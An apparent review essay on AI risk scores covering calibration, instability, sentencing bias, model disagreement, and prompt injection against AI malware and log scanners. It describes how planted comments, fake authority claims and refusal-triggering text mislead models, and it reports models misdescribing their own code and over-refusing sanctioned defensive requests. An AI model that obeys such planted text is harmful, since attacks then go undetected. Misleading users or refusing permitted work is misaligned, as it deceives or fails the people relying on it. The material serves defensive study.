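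The scores of zero are a harsh measure of the models, because the prompts without guidance never specified that the predictions should be for children whom the hotline leaves alone. Code that predicted the recorded outcome was a fair answer to such a vague request. But real requests are often vague, and Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been told to favour. The high score for employment may also overstate the models' ability, because their training probably included research on that well-known dataset, in which the effect of job training is the central question.

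When the prompt explained the setting, 8% of the older models' responses misled the user, either by claiming to estimate the intended outcome when they did not or by misdescribing their own code. Only 2 of the newer models' 1,350 responses did so. Both groups were poor at stating assumptions. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models to train only on untreated cases, just 21% of the correct responses named any assumption that the method depends on.

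The experiment did not test whether models detect a bad proxy. In the healthcare task, Zhang and Coston supplied cost as the outcome and graded only how the code handled enrolment in the care programme. A response could therefore earn full marks while predicting cost instead of need. A bad proxy is harder to fix in code, because the records may contain no better measure of need.

### What calibration measures

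A score is well calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. Suppose a model gives 100 people a 30% risk and 45 of them have the outcome. The model has underestimated the group's risk by 15 percentage points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a true risk of 30% would produce 45 or more cases in only about one such group in a thousand. A service that offers support to everyone above 40% would therefore exclude all 100 people, although their actual risk qualifies them.

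To summarise such errors in one number, researchers sort people into groups with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − o_b|

Here n_b is the number of people in group b, N is the total number of people, p_b is the group's average score and o_b is the share of the group who had the outcome. The formula averages the gaps between prediction and reality, giving larger groups more weight. In this invented example, the 100 people belong to a population of 1,000:

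| Score | People | Had the outcome | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 48 (8%) | 2 points | 1.2 points |
| 30% | 100 | 45 (45%) | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 300 | 150 (50%) | 10 points | 3.0 points |
| All | 1,000 | 243 | | 5.7 points |

The modest ECE of 5.7 points includes a group whose risk is 50% higher than its score. Errors can also cancel out within a group. If 30 of the 100 people scored at 30% had the outcome, the score would look perfect. But if 25 of those 30 were among the 50 younger people and 5 were among the 50 older ones, the score would be 20 points too low for the young and 20 points too high for the old. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for such patterns in twelve language models on four sets of test questions. They found them in many combinations of model and test, though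 some models erred in the same direction throughout.

Calibration is separate from ranking, which means giving higher scores to people at higher risk. Doubling every score from a well-calibrated model would keep the order the same but make the probabilities wrong. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

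Language models often rank people reasonably well but get the level of risk wrong. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found this in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, using questions based on US census data. Models trained to follow instructions were overconfident when the researchers derived the risk from multiple-choice answers, and much better calibrated when asked to state a probability. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini's scores for a given task were often systematically too high or too low, even when the ranking was good.

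*MedJev* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a medical model of the same name was tested on hospital outcomes it had not been trained to predict. The model gave patients an average 31.2% chance of dying in hospital, but only 2.6% died. Its ECE was 28.6 points, exactly the difference between those two figures, which means that the model did not underestimate the risk in any score group. Because the error was in a consistent direction, it was easy to correct. After the researchers adjusted the scores using actual outcomes, the ECE fell to 0.7 points and the AUROC did not change.

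### Why calibration differs between tasks

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) shows how easily readers could blame a language model for another component's faults. The paper's credit-scoring system, built from 32,581 loan applications, uses four sets of decision trees and two small neural networks to calculate the probability that a borrower will default. A very small language model, phi-2, then receives the main factors behind the score and writes an explanation for the loan officer, but it does not influence the score.

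The score ranked borrowers very well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its calibration error was 11.7 points, more than twice the researchers' limit of 5. They attributed this partly to their training method, which improves the detection of defaults but makes the probabilities less accurate. They did not apply a standard adjustment, which would probably have reduced the error.

The language model failed in a different way. In the one case that Pratama and Tseng audited, an applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow the same amount, and the system put the chance of default at 94%. The explanation attributed this to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture. According to the method used to identify the factors behind the score, all three had lowered the risk. The size of the loan had raised it most, but the explanation did not mention it. A rejected applicant who acted on that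 explanation would try to change the wrong things. However, one case from a tiny model cannot show how often this happens, and the method for identifying the factors was itself unreliable.

Frontier language models did much better in Lorenz and Fritz (2026), *Scalable Delphi*. They estimated how often AI agents succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tests. For each estimate, the researchers hid one result, gave the model the remaining results with descriptions of the agents and tests, and averaged five answers written from different expert viewpoints. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had calibration errors between 1.6 and 4.1 points. Their individual estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average result.

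The tasks have little in common, so the contrast with the credit study does not show that language models are better calibrated than conventional models. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) offers a more useful comparison because it tested GPT-5 on medical events.

| Source | System | Task | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and Fritz | GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 | An agent's success rate on a set of tests | 1.6–4.1 points |
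| *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* | GPT-5 | Clinical events | 4.2 points |
| Pratama and Tseng | Decision trees and neural networks | Whether a borrower defaults | 11.7 points |
| *MedJev* | MedJev, before adjustment | Whether a patient dies in hospital | 28.6 points |
| *MedJev* | Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model | Whether a patient dies in hospital | 42.6 points |

Whether a patient dies is much harder to predict than an agent's success rate, because it is a single outcome rather than an average over 40 to 1,507 tests. Predictions of single outcomes can still be well calibrated. If 2.6% of patients die, a model that gives every patient a 2.6% risk is perfectly calibrated overall, though useless for choosing whom to treat. GPT-5's result also suggests that a language model can be fairly well calibrated on medical outcomes.

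The information in the prompt probably matters more. Lorenz and Fritz gave the models up to 22 comparable results, which indicated the approximate range of likely values. A model given one patient's record also needs the death rate for similar patients in that hospital, which the record does not contain. The missing base rate is a plausible explanation for the consistently excessive scores in *MedJev*, but no study here tested this directly by adding the base rate to the same medical prompts.

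*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Model size may explain some of the gap between GPT-5 and the far smaller Qwen3.5-9B, but frontier models also have uneven results. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026), frontier models gave realistic estimates of how long cancer patients would live, but their calibration varied between groups of patients, and they ranked individuals less accurately than a conventional model trained on the task.

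An organisation that records outcomes can recalibrate its scores. In the simplest version, it replaces 30% with 45% for everyone in that group. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* found that language models' raw probabilities for three medical conditions were mostly close to 0 or 1, and that recalibration made them about as accurate as those of the best conventional models. However, one common recalibration method squeezed the probabilities into a narrow band, which made them less useful for decisions than the raw scores in two of the three datasets.

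A hospital would also need its own data to correct each prediction, because the adjustments in *MedJev* did not reliably carry over from one outcome to another. Recalibration also cannot fix a wrong target. If a hospital recalibrated a cost-based score against its own bills, the score would predict cost more accurately but still understate the needs of its Black patients.

### Scores that move for no good reason

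A score is unstable if it changes when nothing relevant to the risk has changed. A stable score can still be wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found this combination in language models that had to describe risks in words. Most used their terms consistently but did not match them well to the probabilities. GPT-5.4 matched them well when describing how likely an event was, but it too did badly when describing how uncertain an estimate was.

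Conventional models can be unstable as well. When Pratama and Tseng changed the inputs to their credit score by about 1%, the estimated probability of default moved by 7.8 points on average and by 33 points in the worst case. Language models have additional sources of instability because they take free text as input, their instructions can be phrased in many ways, and their output for the same question may vary between runs.

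In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested whether irrelevant details affect language models' estimates of a patient's risk of psychiatric hospitalisation. They invented 50 patients, each described by 15 relevant facts such as diagnosis and sleep. They then added up to 50 irrelevant facts, five at a time, including eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient liked chocolate. Four models scored every version five times under each of four differently worded instructions, producing 44,000 scores. The researchers measured instability as the absolute difference between a patient's average scores with and without the extra facts.

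For each combination of model and wording, they tested whether instability grew as the facts piled up. It did in 10 of the 16 combinations, by the usual statistical standard:

| Model | Wordings under which instability grew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 of 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 |

The paper's summary overstates this result by reporting a significant effect across all models and wordings. But a model that showed no growth was not necessarily stable. In all four models, the first five irrelevant facts caused the largest shift, and a score that jumps once and then stays the same will show little growth. Part of that jump may come from the measure itself. The averages of two sets of five runs will rarely match exactly, so the absolute difference between them would be above zero even if the added facts had no effect.

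The wording of the instructions also changed the results. Telling a model to reason logically and give each factor a numerical weight generally produced the most instability, and telling it to act as a clinical expert produced the least. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* similarly found that predictions of death among intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain varied substantially with the prompt.

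The models in Panda and colleagues' study gave reasons for their scores, although these may not describe how they reached them. One model cited a driving licence as a reason for higher risk, because it was a "potential barrier to accessing care". Giving blood and picking up litter were cited as reasons for lower risk. A few of the supposedly irrelevant facts, such as exercise and relationship status, could reasonably interest a psychiatrist, so some of the changes in the scores may have been justified, but this doesn't justify changes based on favourite sports.

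### Inconsistency and bias in sentencing

When changing an irrelevant fact changes a score, the effect may be random or may consistently favour one group. Suppose a researcher takes 100 criminal cases, changes the defendant from a man to a woman, and finds that the model's sentence changes in 18 of them. If nine sentences become longer and nine shorter, the model is inconsistent but shows no bias. If 16 become shorter and two longer, it favours women.

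*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue et al., 2025) measured both on a large scale. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese court judgments and changed one fact at a time to produce 177,100 versions of the cases. The facts included the defendant's sex and wealth, and procedural matters such as whether the court broadcast the trial. For each fact, the researchers left out crimes to which it was legally relevant, as the defendant's occupation is to bribery. They then had 16 language models decide the sentences.

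When the models were set to be as predictable as possible, changing a fact changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average, or around 18% by another figure in the same paper. Some of this could be randomness, since language models may give different answers to identical questions even at that setting, but randomness is much less likely to explain the bias. The researchers tested 96 facts for each model, and about five would look significant by chance at the usual standard. For 14 of the 15 models tested at that setting, more facts looked significant than chance could reasonably explain. The biases tended to resemble those in real courts, with shorter sentences for women and longer ones for defendants registered as rural residents.

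Models that sentenced defendants less consistently showed fewer significant biases, probably because random variation hid them. Making a model more predictable may therefore expose a bias without reducing it. Averaging several answers would likewise remove most of the random variation, but a woman would still get a shorter average sentence than a man for the same crime.

Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step. Their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so they should not be taken for competent judges. But the problem also affects stronger models. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 300 cases based on COMPAS records, changing the defendant's name or race, the source of the risk assessment, or the framing of the question. The decisions changed more often than in the invented criminal cases that the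 study gave to 11 models.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Several models can perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. For example, a prison service might have two models that are right equally often, but one rates a prisoner as high risk and the other rates him as low risk.

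The best evidence on how often this happens in prisons is about RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It uses logistic regression, an old statistical method, rather than a language model. It combines 43 facts about each prisoner to rate their risk as low, medium or high. Staff and judges consider the rating when deciding on parole and prison conditions.

Singh and Castillo used their improved records to build simple points-based alternatives to RisCanvi. They found 78 that were similarly accurate and had similar differences in error rates between groups of prisoners. They applied these to 1,881 people released in 2019, about 29% of whom returned to prison for a new crime. Two models picked at random classified 91% of people the same way, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The models disagreed on the remaining 570 or so people, most of whom scored close to the line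 between high and low risk.

The models could have disagreed much more. Two models disagree about a person when exactly one of them is wrong, so how often they agree depends on how many mistakes they share. If each of the 78 models were wrong about 35% of people and the errors were spread as evenly as possible, average agreement would fall to about 54%, according to a formula that Singh and Castillo derive. The actual models mostly misjudged the same people, even though they gave quite different weights to the 43 facts.

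The 91% figure may not apply elsewhere. All the models came from one simple family, and the researchers required each of them to raise a prisoner's score for adverse facts and lower it for progress in rehabilitation. These restrictions probably increased agreement, and earlier studies of COMPAS data often found much more disagreement. There is less evidence on language models, but when Lorenz and Fritz asked them to estimate the risk from ransomware, switching models changed the first answers by 4.8 points on average, while switching the expert viewpoint within the same model changed them by 2.4. An institution that replaces its language model may therefore change people's scores even if it keeps the same prompt.

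Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

| System, tested on 2019 releases | Non-reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 5% | 16% |
| A typical new model | 43% | 83% |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 28% | 69% |

Compared with a typical new model, the policy would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed nearly 80 more who reoffended. Raising a single model's threshold would have a similar effect, so the figures do not show that the policy needs 78 models to work. RisCanvi flagged few people, whether or not they reoffended. It missed 84% of reoffenders, and its overall accuracy was about the same as that of predicting that nobody would reoffend. It still made fewer errors in total than a typical new model,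 about 530 compared with 670, but most of its errors were missed reoffenders, while most of the new model's were false alarms.

### Does arbitrariness wrong the person scored?

Even if disagreement affects only a minority, some people think it wrongs those it affects. The argument runs as follows:

1. A prison service may impose stricter conditions on someone because of a risk score only if it has a reason that concerns that person.
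2. For some prisoners, one model gives a high score and an equally accurate model gives a low one.
3. If the models are equally accurate, the service has no good reason to believe the high score over the low one.
4. The prisoner's conditions then depend on which model the service happened to adopt, which has nothing to do with the prisoner.
5. The service therefore wrongs the prisoner by imposing stricter conditions on the basis of the high score.

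Singh and Castillo's results support the second premise, at least for borderline cases. The third premise is more doubtful because two models can be equally accurate overall while one is better at judging young men or people with long records. If the service had tested the models and found such a difference, it would have a reason to trust the better one for those people. A service that adopted a model for its overall accuracy alone cannot use this defence.

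The first premise is the hardest to settle. Every system with a threshold treats some nearly identical people differently, and few would say that an exam wrongs a student who misses the pass mark by one point. A single risk model likewise applies one rule to everyone. However, a student knows the pass mark and can study for it, while prisoners usually cannot see how the model calculates their scores and cannot change some of the facts it uses, such as their age at their first offence. The case for saying that a threshold wrongs people is therefore stronger when the rule is hidden and the penalty is severe.

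A common reply is that human judges vary too. Decisions about prisoners have always depended partly on who reads the file, and a fixed model at least treats identical files identically. The evidence for human variation is strong. Lorenz and Fritz compared two panels of cybersecurity experts who had estimated the same risks, and the panels' averages differed by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one of the panels. Singh and Castillo cite research showing that experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending, so removing the model might leave prisoners worse off.

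Arbitrariness alone is not a reason for prisons to reject a model, because the model is an improvement if the alternative is a more arbitrary person. But an individual prisoner may still have a complaint, because the arbitrariness of human assessors does not justify the model's. A model can also make an unlucky score permanent, because it will give the same file the same score at every review, while a new assessor might not.

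The comparison with human judges also leaves out how much easier it is to detect disagreement between models. A prison service cannot ask 78 psychologists to assess every prisoner, but it can quickly run 78 simple models and find out which prisoners' scores depend on the choice of model. It therefore has little excuse for ignoring the disagreement. The same is true of a hospital whose language model gives a patient different scores when the instructions are reworded, since the hospital can run several wordings and compare the results.

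How the institution should handle the disagreement depends on what the score is for. Singh and Castillo defend using the lowest score only for punitive decisions, where overestimating the risk harms the person scored. If a hospital used the lowest of several scores to decide who gets extra care, it would withhold that care whenever the scores disagreed about whether a patient qualified.

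## Inputs written to mislead the model

A patient's favourite season can shift a risk score unintentionally, but people who know that a model will read their words can also try to change its output on purpose. They often can, because the people these systems assess supply much of the evidence. Users write the posts that a platform moderates, intruders choose part of what a server records about them, and loan applicants fill in their own forms.

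### Evidence and instructions in one channel

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) describes a typical malware scanner, which tells a language model to act as a malware analyst and then pastes in the suspect file. The model reads the instructions and the file as one run of text and has no dependable way to tell where one ends and the other begins. Cohen compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs something a visitor typed into a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, but today's language models have no equally reliable way to keep the two apart.

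Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places text in material that a model has to read, so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted information. The attack is indirect because the attacker doesn't need to use the model's own interface. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake, Liu and colleagues with introducing and systematising the idea.

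A user who posts a threat might add a note, apparently from the platform's staff, saying they have approved the post. An intruder guessing passwords might enter a sentence meant for the model instead of a username, and the server will record it in the log. A loan applicant might upload a letter with a passage that looks like the bank's own confirmation of their income. Overstating income on the form would be an ordinary lie, but the letter is an injection because it passes off the applicant's words as the bank's.

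Attackers can also disguise the content itself, for instance by misspelling a slur or encrypting malware. This works on classifiers too, because it changes how the item looks rather than how the model interprets its task. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports a borderline case, in which phishing emails contained harmless text hidden from recipients, including an entire romance novel. The novel gave the model no instructions but was meant to make the email look more innocent. Sublime Security, which found the emails, did not see the trick work.

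Poisoning training data happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the examples developers use to train a model. Deleting a hostile log entry stops an injection but does not repair a poisoned model. An attacker can also flood a queue with more items than staff can check, which can succeed even if the model judges every item correctly.

### An experiment on security logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026), Pandey and Bhujang tested how well a language model handles logs that contain hostile text. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and generated 200 artificial log entries for each test, 120 of them malicious. They added hostile text to one field of each malicious entry, choosing fields that a real attacker could control. The model then had to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

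The researchers tested four kinds of hostile text: direct commands, false claims of authority, imitations of the system's own formatting, and instructions made to look encoded. They tried each kind on all three tasks, first without a defence and then with each of three simple defences, for a total of 48 conditions. The hostile text succeeded if the model labelled the entry harmless, left out or played down the attack in its summary, or recommended doing nothing.

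| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and a phrase filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

Summaries were the easiest output to distort, partly because a summary can go wrong in more ways than a label. In the worst condition, the hostile text misled the model in 96% of summaries, but none explicitly called the entry benign. A monitoring system that checked only for wrong labels would have missed all these failures.

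The averages understate the risk from a competent attacker because they include kinds of text that hardly ever worked, which such an attacker would avoid. Direct commands never changed a label, and text made to look encoded failed in every condition. With the strongest defence, one kind of text still misled the model in 38% of summaries, more than twice the average of 16%.

The experiment cannot show how often current models fail, because it tested one small, old model on artificial logs and the attacker could not adjust the text after seeing the results. Pandey and Bhujang also give a good reason not to extrapolate. Their simple simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that direct commands would succeed against an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the actual rate was zero.

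### Tests of newer models

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a larger and more recent test. In March 2026, the company found scripts on its platform containing comments meant to convince AI reviewers that the code was harmless. It added similar comments to 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, then tested seven unnamed models on them in 18,400 queries. Adding 20 comments did not reduce detection by any of the three most advanced models, but detection by one of the four cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than they had without any, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious.

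File size affected detection much more than comments did. Even without added comments, the models caught nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 18% of those over three megabytes. Comments make up less than 1% of a file mostly when the file is very large, so size may help explain the drop in detection that Cloudflare emphasises, from 67% to 53%, for files with that share of comments. Among scripts of similar size, adding 20 comments changed detection by about seven percentage points at most. The test included no harmless scripts, so it did not measure whether the more suspicious models would have raised more false alarms.

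Some models are misled far more easily than others. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) planted a false account of a program's purpose in 35 malicious files. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 30 of them harmless, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 judged none harmless. GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the files below malicious, usually as "suspicious", but it had already rated at least nine of those 25 as suspicious before the tampering. A lower rating can still help an attacker if analysts work through the most serious alerts first.

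### Attempts in real malware

The earliest documented attempt to mislead AI models with text placed in malware failed. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the sample, which someone uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, in June 2025. It contained a prompt meant to make AI models abandon their instructions and report no malware. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, continued their analysis. In a test described in Check Point's *AI Evasion* (2025), the company's analysis system flagged the file and noted the attempted prompt injection. The malware looked unfinished, so it may have been only an experiment.

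Others soon tried the same approach. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traces such text through 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. One short note claiming that a file was harmless reappeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Copying such a note takes almost no effort, so attackers have little reason to leave it out even if it usually fails.

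Schneier (June 2026) reported in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that at least one developer had added text about nuclear and biological weapons to spyware, apparently to make AI models refuse to analyse it. The text was in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. An attacker who uses this method only needs to stop the model from answering, not persuade it that the file is safe.

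Cohen tested a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm that used the same trick. Claude refused in every set-up he tried, and Gemini refused when called by software but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified both the malicious code and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the models had begun to describe the suspicious code before a guardrail, a separate safety layer, replaced the answer with a refusal.

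According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used a similar comment in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The comment suggests that the group expected an AI scanner, but it does not prove that one was fooled.

Models can refuse to help defenders even when no attacker has tried to trigger a refusal. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from students who were defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 34.3% of those about malware, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the students' authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the mentions of authorisation from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. Telling a scanner that its work is authorised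 may therefore do little to prevent refusals, though newer models may respond differently.

A refusal is most dangerous if the pipeline treats a missing answer as a clean result. Suppose a scanner reads 100,000 files, 200 of them malicious, and half of the malicious files contain text that triggers a refusal. If the model also refuses one harmless file in 1,000, it will refuse about 200 files in all. A pipeline that passes these files lets through 100 pieces of malware. If it sends them to a person instead, about half of the files in that short queue will be malicious, compared with 0.2% of all the files scanned.

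The pipeline therefore needs a third outcome, "not assessed", alongside "harmful" and "harmless". ESET advises treating a missing answer as a reason for further checks, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026). The same should apply to garbled answers, which Cloudflare got from some advanced models when a script contained 1,000 comments. But attackers could abuse the new outcome by submitting thousands of harmless files that trigger refusals, so the team still needs a quick way to sort unassessed files.

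### Keeping untrusted text apart

The simplest defence is to mark which text comes from outside and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, this cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Choi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to treat a file's claims about itself as unverified, which reduced the number of malicious files it judged harmless from 29 to 15 out of 35. This is a large improvement, but 15 is still far too many. The model receives the warning and the hostile text in the same input, so the warning helps only if the model gives it more weight.

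It is safer to remove text that the pipeline does not need. Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from code and replacing variable names with neutral ones before the analysis, because neither change affects what the program does. A moderation system cannot do the same with a post, because it has to judge the words themselves.

Filters are meant to remove only the hostile text. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) tested two layers of filtering on 20 security alerts with planted instructions. A filter based on fixed rules caught three, while a check by a language model caught 18. With so few cases, the language model's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The study used a single open model, Gemma 3, and did not report how often either layer blocked harmless alerts.

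False alarms could be a serious problem for such detectors. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers meant to detect signs of an injection in a model's internal activity. In earlier tests, they had an AUROC of 0.93–0.98, close to perfect ranking. But simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the text, scored 0.91–0.98 in the same kind of test without detecting the injection itself. Probes trained in the standard way also flagged most harmless cases that closely resembled the attacks. Security teams handle many such cases, including reports that quote an attacker's text to warn colleagues.

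Developers can also train a model to resist hostile text. Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *SecureCAI*, report that their training reduced attack success by 94.7%, to 4.3%, while the model remained 95.1% accurate on ordinary security tasks. They measured this on attacks they had assembled themselves, and new attacks may work better. *NetInjectBench* (2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted to existing defences got past several of them.

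A low success rate also offers limited protection against somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 4.3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 16 attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once. At 11.8%, the average success rate with Pandey and Bhujang's strongest defence, six attempts are enough. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, and each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attacker.

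### Tracking where text came from

A pipeline can record who supplied a passage instead of judging whether it looks hostile. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) calls this provenance tracking. The software labels anything from an outside source as untrusted and prevents it from triggering sensitive actions such as sending an email or exporting records. Ordinary code enforces the restriction, so it holds even if the model follows malicious instructions in the text.

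Provenance can also improve the evidence the model receives. Choi and colleagues propose that software check the claims in a file before the model reads them and mark each as verified, unverified or contradicted. If a file names a well-known company as its maker, the software can check its digital signature. In the loan example, the bank's own system would show whether staff had confirmed the applicant's income, regardless of what was in the letter.

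Every step of the pipeline has to preserve the labels that mark text as trusted or untrusted. If one model summarises a log and passes the summary to another, the second may receive an intruder's claim in the first model's words. The safe rule is to treat a summary as untrusted if any of its sources were, but a pipeline that follows this rule may soon have little trusted text left.

Provenance also does not show whether a statement is true. If an intruder takes over an employee's account, false messages sent from it still appear to come from a trusted source. In moderation, nearly all the relevant text comes from users. Provenance can expose a note falsely presented as coming from staff, but a post's wording can still influence the verdict because the model has to judge that wording.

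### Requiring evidence for a harmless verdict

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields that support any harmless verdict, and that it recommend inaction only if software can check the evidence. The stricter requirement is most useful for harmless verdicts because attackers usually want them. The AIDA system described earlier has a similar rule for closing alerts.

The rule works only if the attacker could not have written the cited field. In the backup example, a file name containing "backup" should not count as evidence, because a thief could have chosen it. An approved change record is much better evidence if the intruder cannot access the change system. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) assumes that attackers can write text that appears verbatim in the logs, and argues for fixed checks on what enters the prompt instead of relying on the model's judgement.

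Models are not yet good at citing evidence, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *APTInvestBench*, eleven models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could reveal, but their citations adequately supported only 25.0%. The tests measured proof of attacks rather than proof that activity was harmless, but the results suggest that a strict citation rule would take up analysts' time by sending them many harmless alerts for which the model had found the evidence but not cited it properly.

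### Conventional detection alongside the model

Text meant for a language model usually has no effect on software that doesn't interpret language. The analysis that Schneier quotes lists several conventional methods that still work on the 2026 spyware, including behavioural rules and searches for known patterns. Cohen found that the worm could also be detected without a model, through signs such as a package that ran code during installation when it was supposed to contain only type definitions.

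Suppose conventional software misses 20% of malicious files and a language model misses 10%. If their errors are independent and either can block a file, together they miss 2%. If hostile text raises the model's miss rate to 50%, the combined rate rises to 10%, still far below the 50% for the model alone. However, the false alarms of both systems add up.

However, the errors may not be independent. The tampering in Choi and colleagues' study also made Windows Defender, a conventional scanner, miss 10 of the 39 files it had previously detected. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), Juraj Janosik of ESET said that some conventional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells layered security products, but his argument is sound for the cases here.

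A planted message can also help defenders detect an attack. Fetterman notes that the text must be readable to influence a model, so other software can find it too. Few harmless programs contain text telling a malware scanner that they are safe. But some legitimate code contains notes for AI coding tools, and users may joke about AI in their posts, so such text should be treated as a reason to investigate, not as proof of an attack.

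### Limiting what the model may do alone

If hostile text gets past every other defence, the damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. A misled model that only gives advice may produce a bad summary, but one with access to other software could block a customer or, as a support assistant, give an attacker access to an account. *NetInjectBench* tests whether models that manage computer networks refrain from acting when the only authorisation appears in untrusted text. It is safer to have other software check the authorisation against a separate record than to rely on the model to do so.

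Restricting the model to a list of approved actions gives limited protection, because misleading input can still make it choose the wrong one. Gazani and colleagues allow four responses: blocking an address, deleting a file, stopping a process or doing nothing. This prevents the model from running arbitrary commands, but most intruders want it to do nothing. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, false claims of authority changed 15% of labels when the researchers marked the fields as untrusted, and 33% when they also restricted the model to fixed answers.

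A stricter design would let the model raise an alert's priority on its own but never lower it or close the alert. Hostile text could then waste analysts' time but could not hide an attack from them. However, this design would lose much of the time that automation saves, since the savings in Microsoft's phishing trial came mostly from analysts not reading emails that the agent had judged harmless. A company could recover some of that time by letting the model close alerts only when the deciding evidence comes from records that outsiders cannot write to, and having people check a random sample of the closed alerts.

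## Misuse by outsiders and by operators

Attackers who put hostile text in a log rely on the model misjudging something. Other people misuse a system that carries out its task correctly, by using it for a purpose it should not serve. An error is different because the system fails at the task itself, as when a model told to remove threats removes a joke.

More accurate models can make misuse worse. Suppose a government wants to identify its critics, and 5,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 users have criticised it. A model that detects 60% of them exposes 3,000 people, while one that detects 95% exposes 4,750. Errors can add to this harm. With a 1% false-positive rate, the better model would also report 9,950 people who had not criticised the government.

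### The Instagram support assistant

In March 2026 Meta made an AI support assistant available to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and let it reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Hackers used it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), the attacker used a VPN, which hides a user's real location, to appear to be near the account's owner. The attacker then gave the assistant the owner's username and asked it to link the account to a new email address.

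Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains why this worked. Meta says that the assistant "functioned as intended". But a bug in separate code meant the system did not properly check that the email address belonged to the account, so it sent the password reset link to the attacker. The attacker could then log in unless the owner had switched on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

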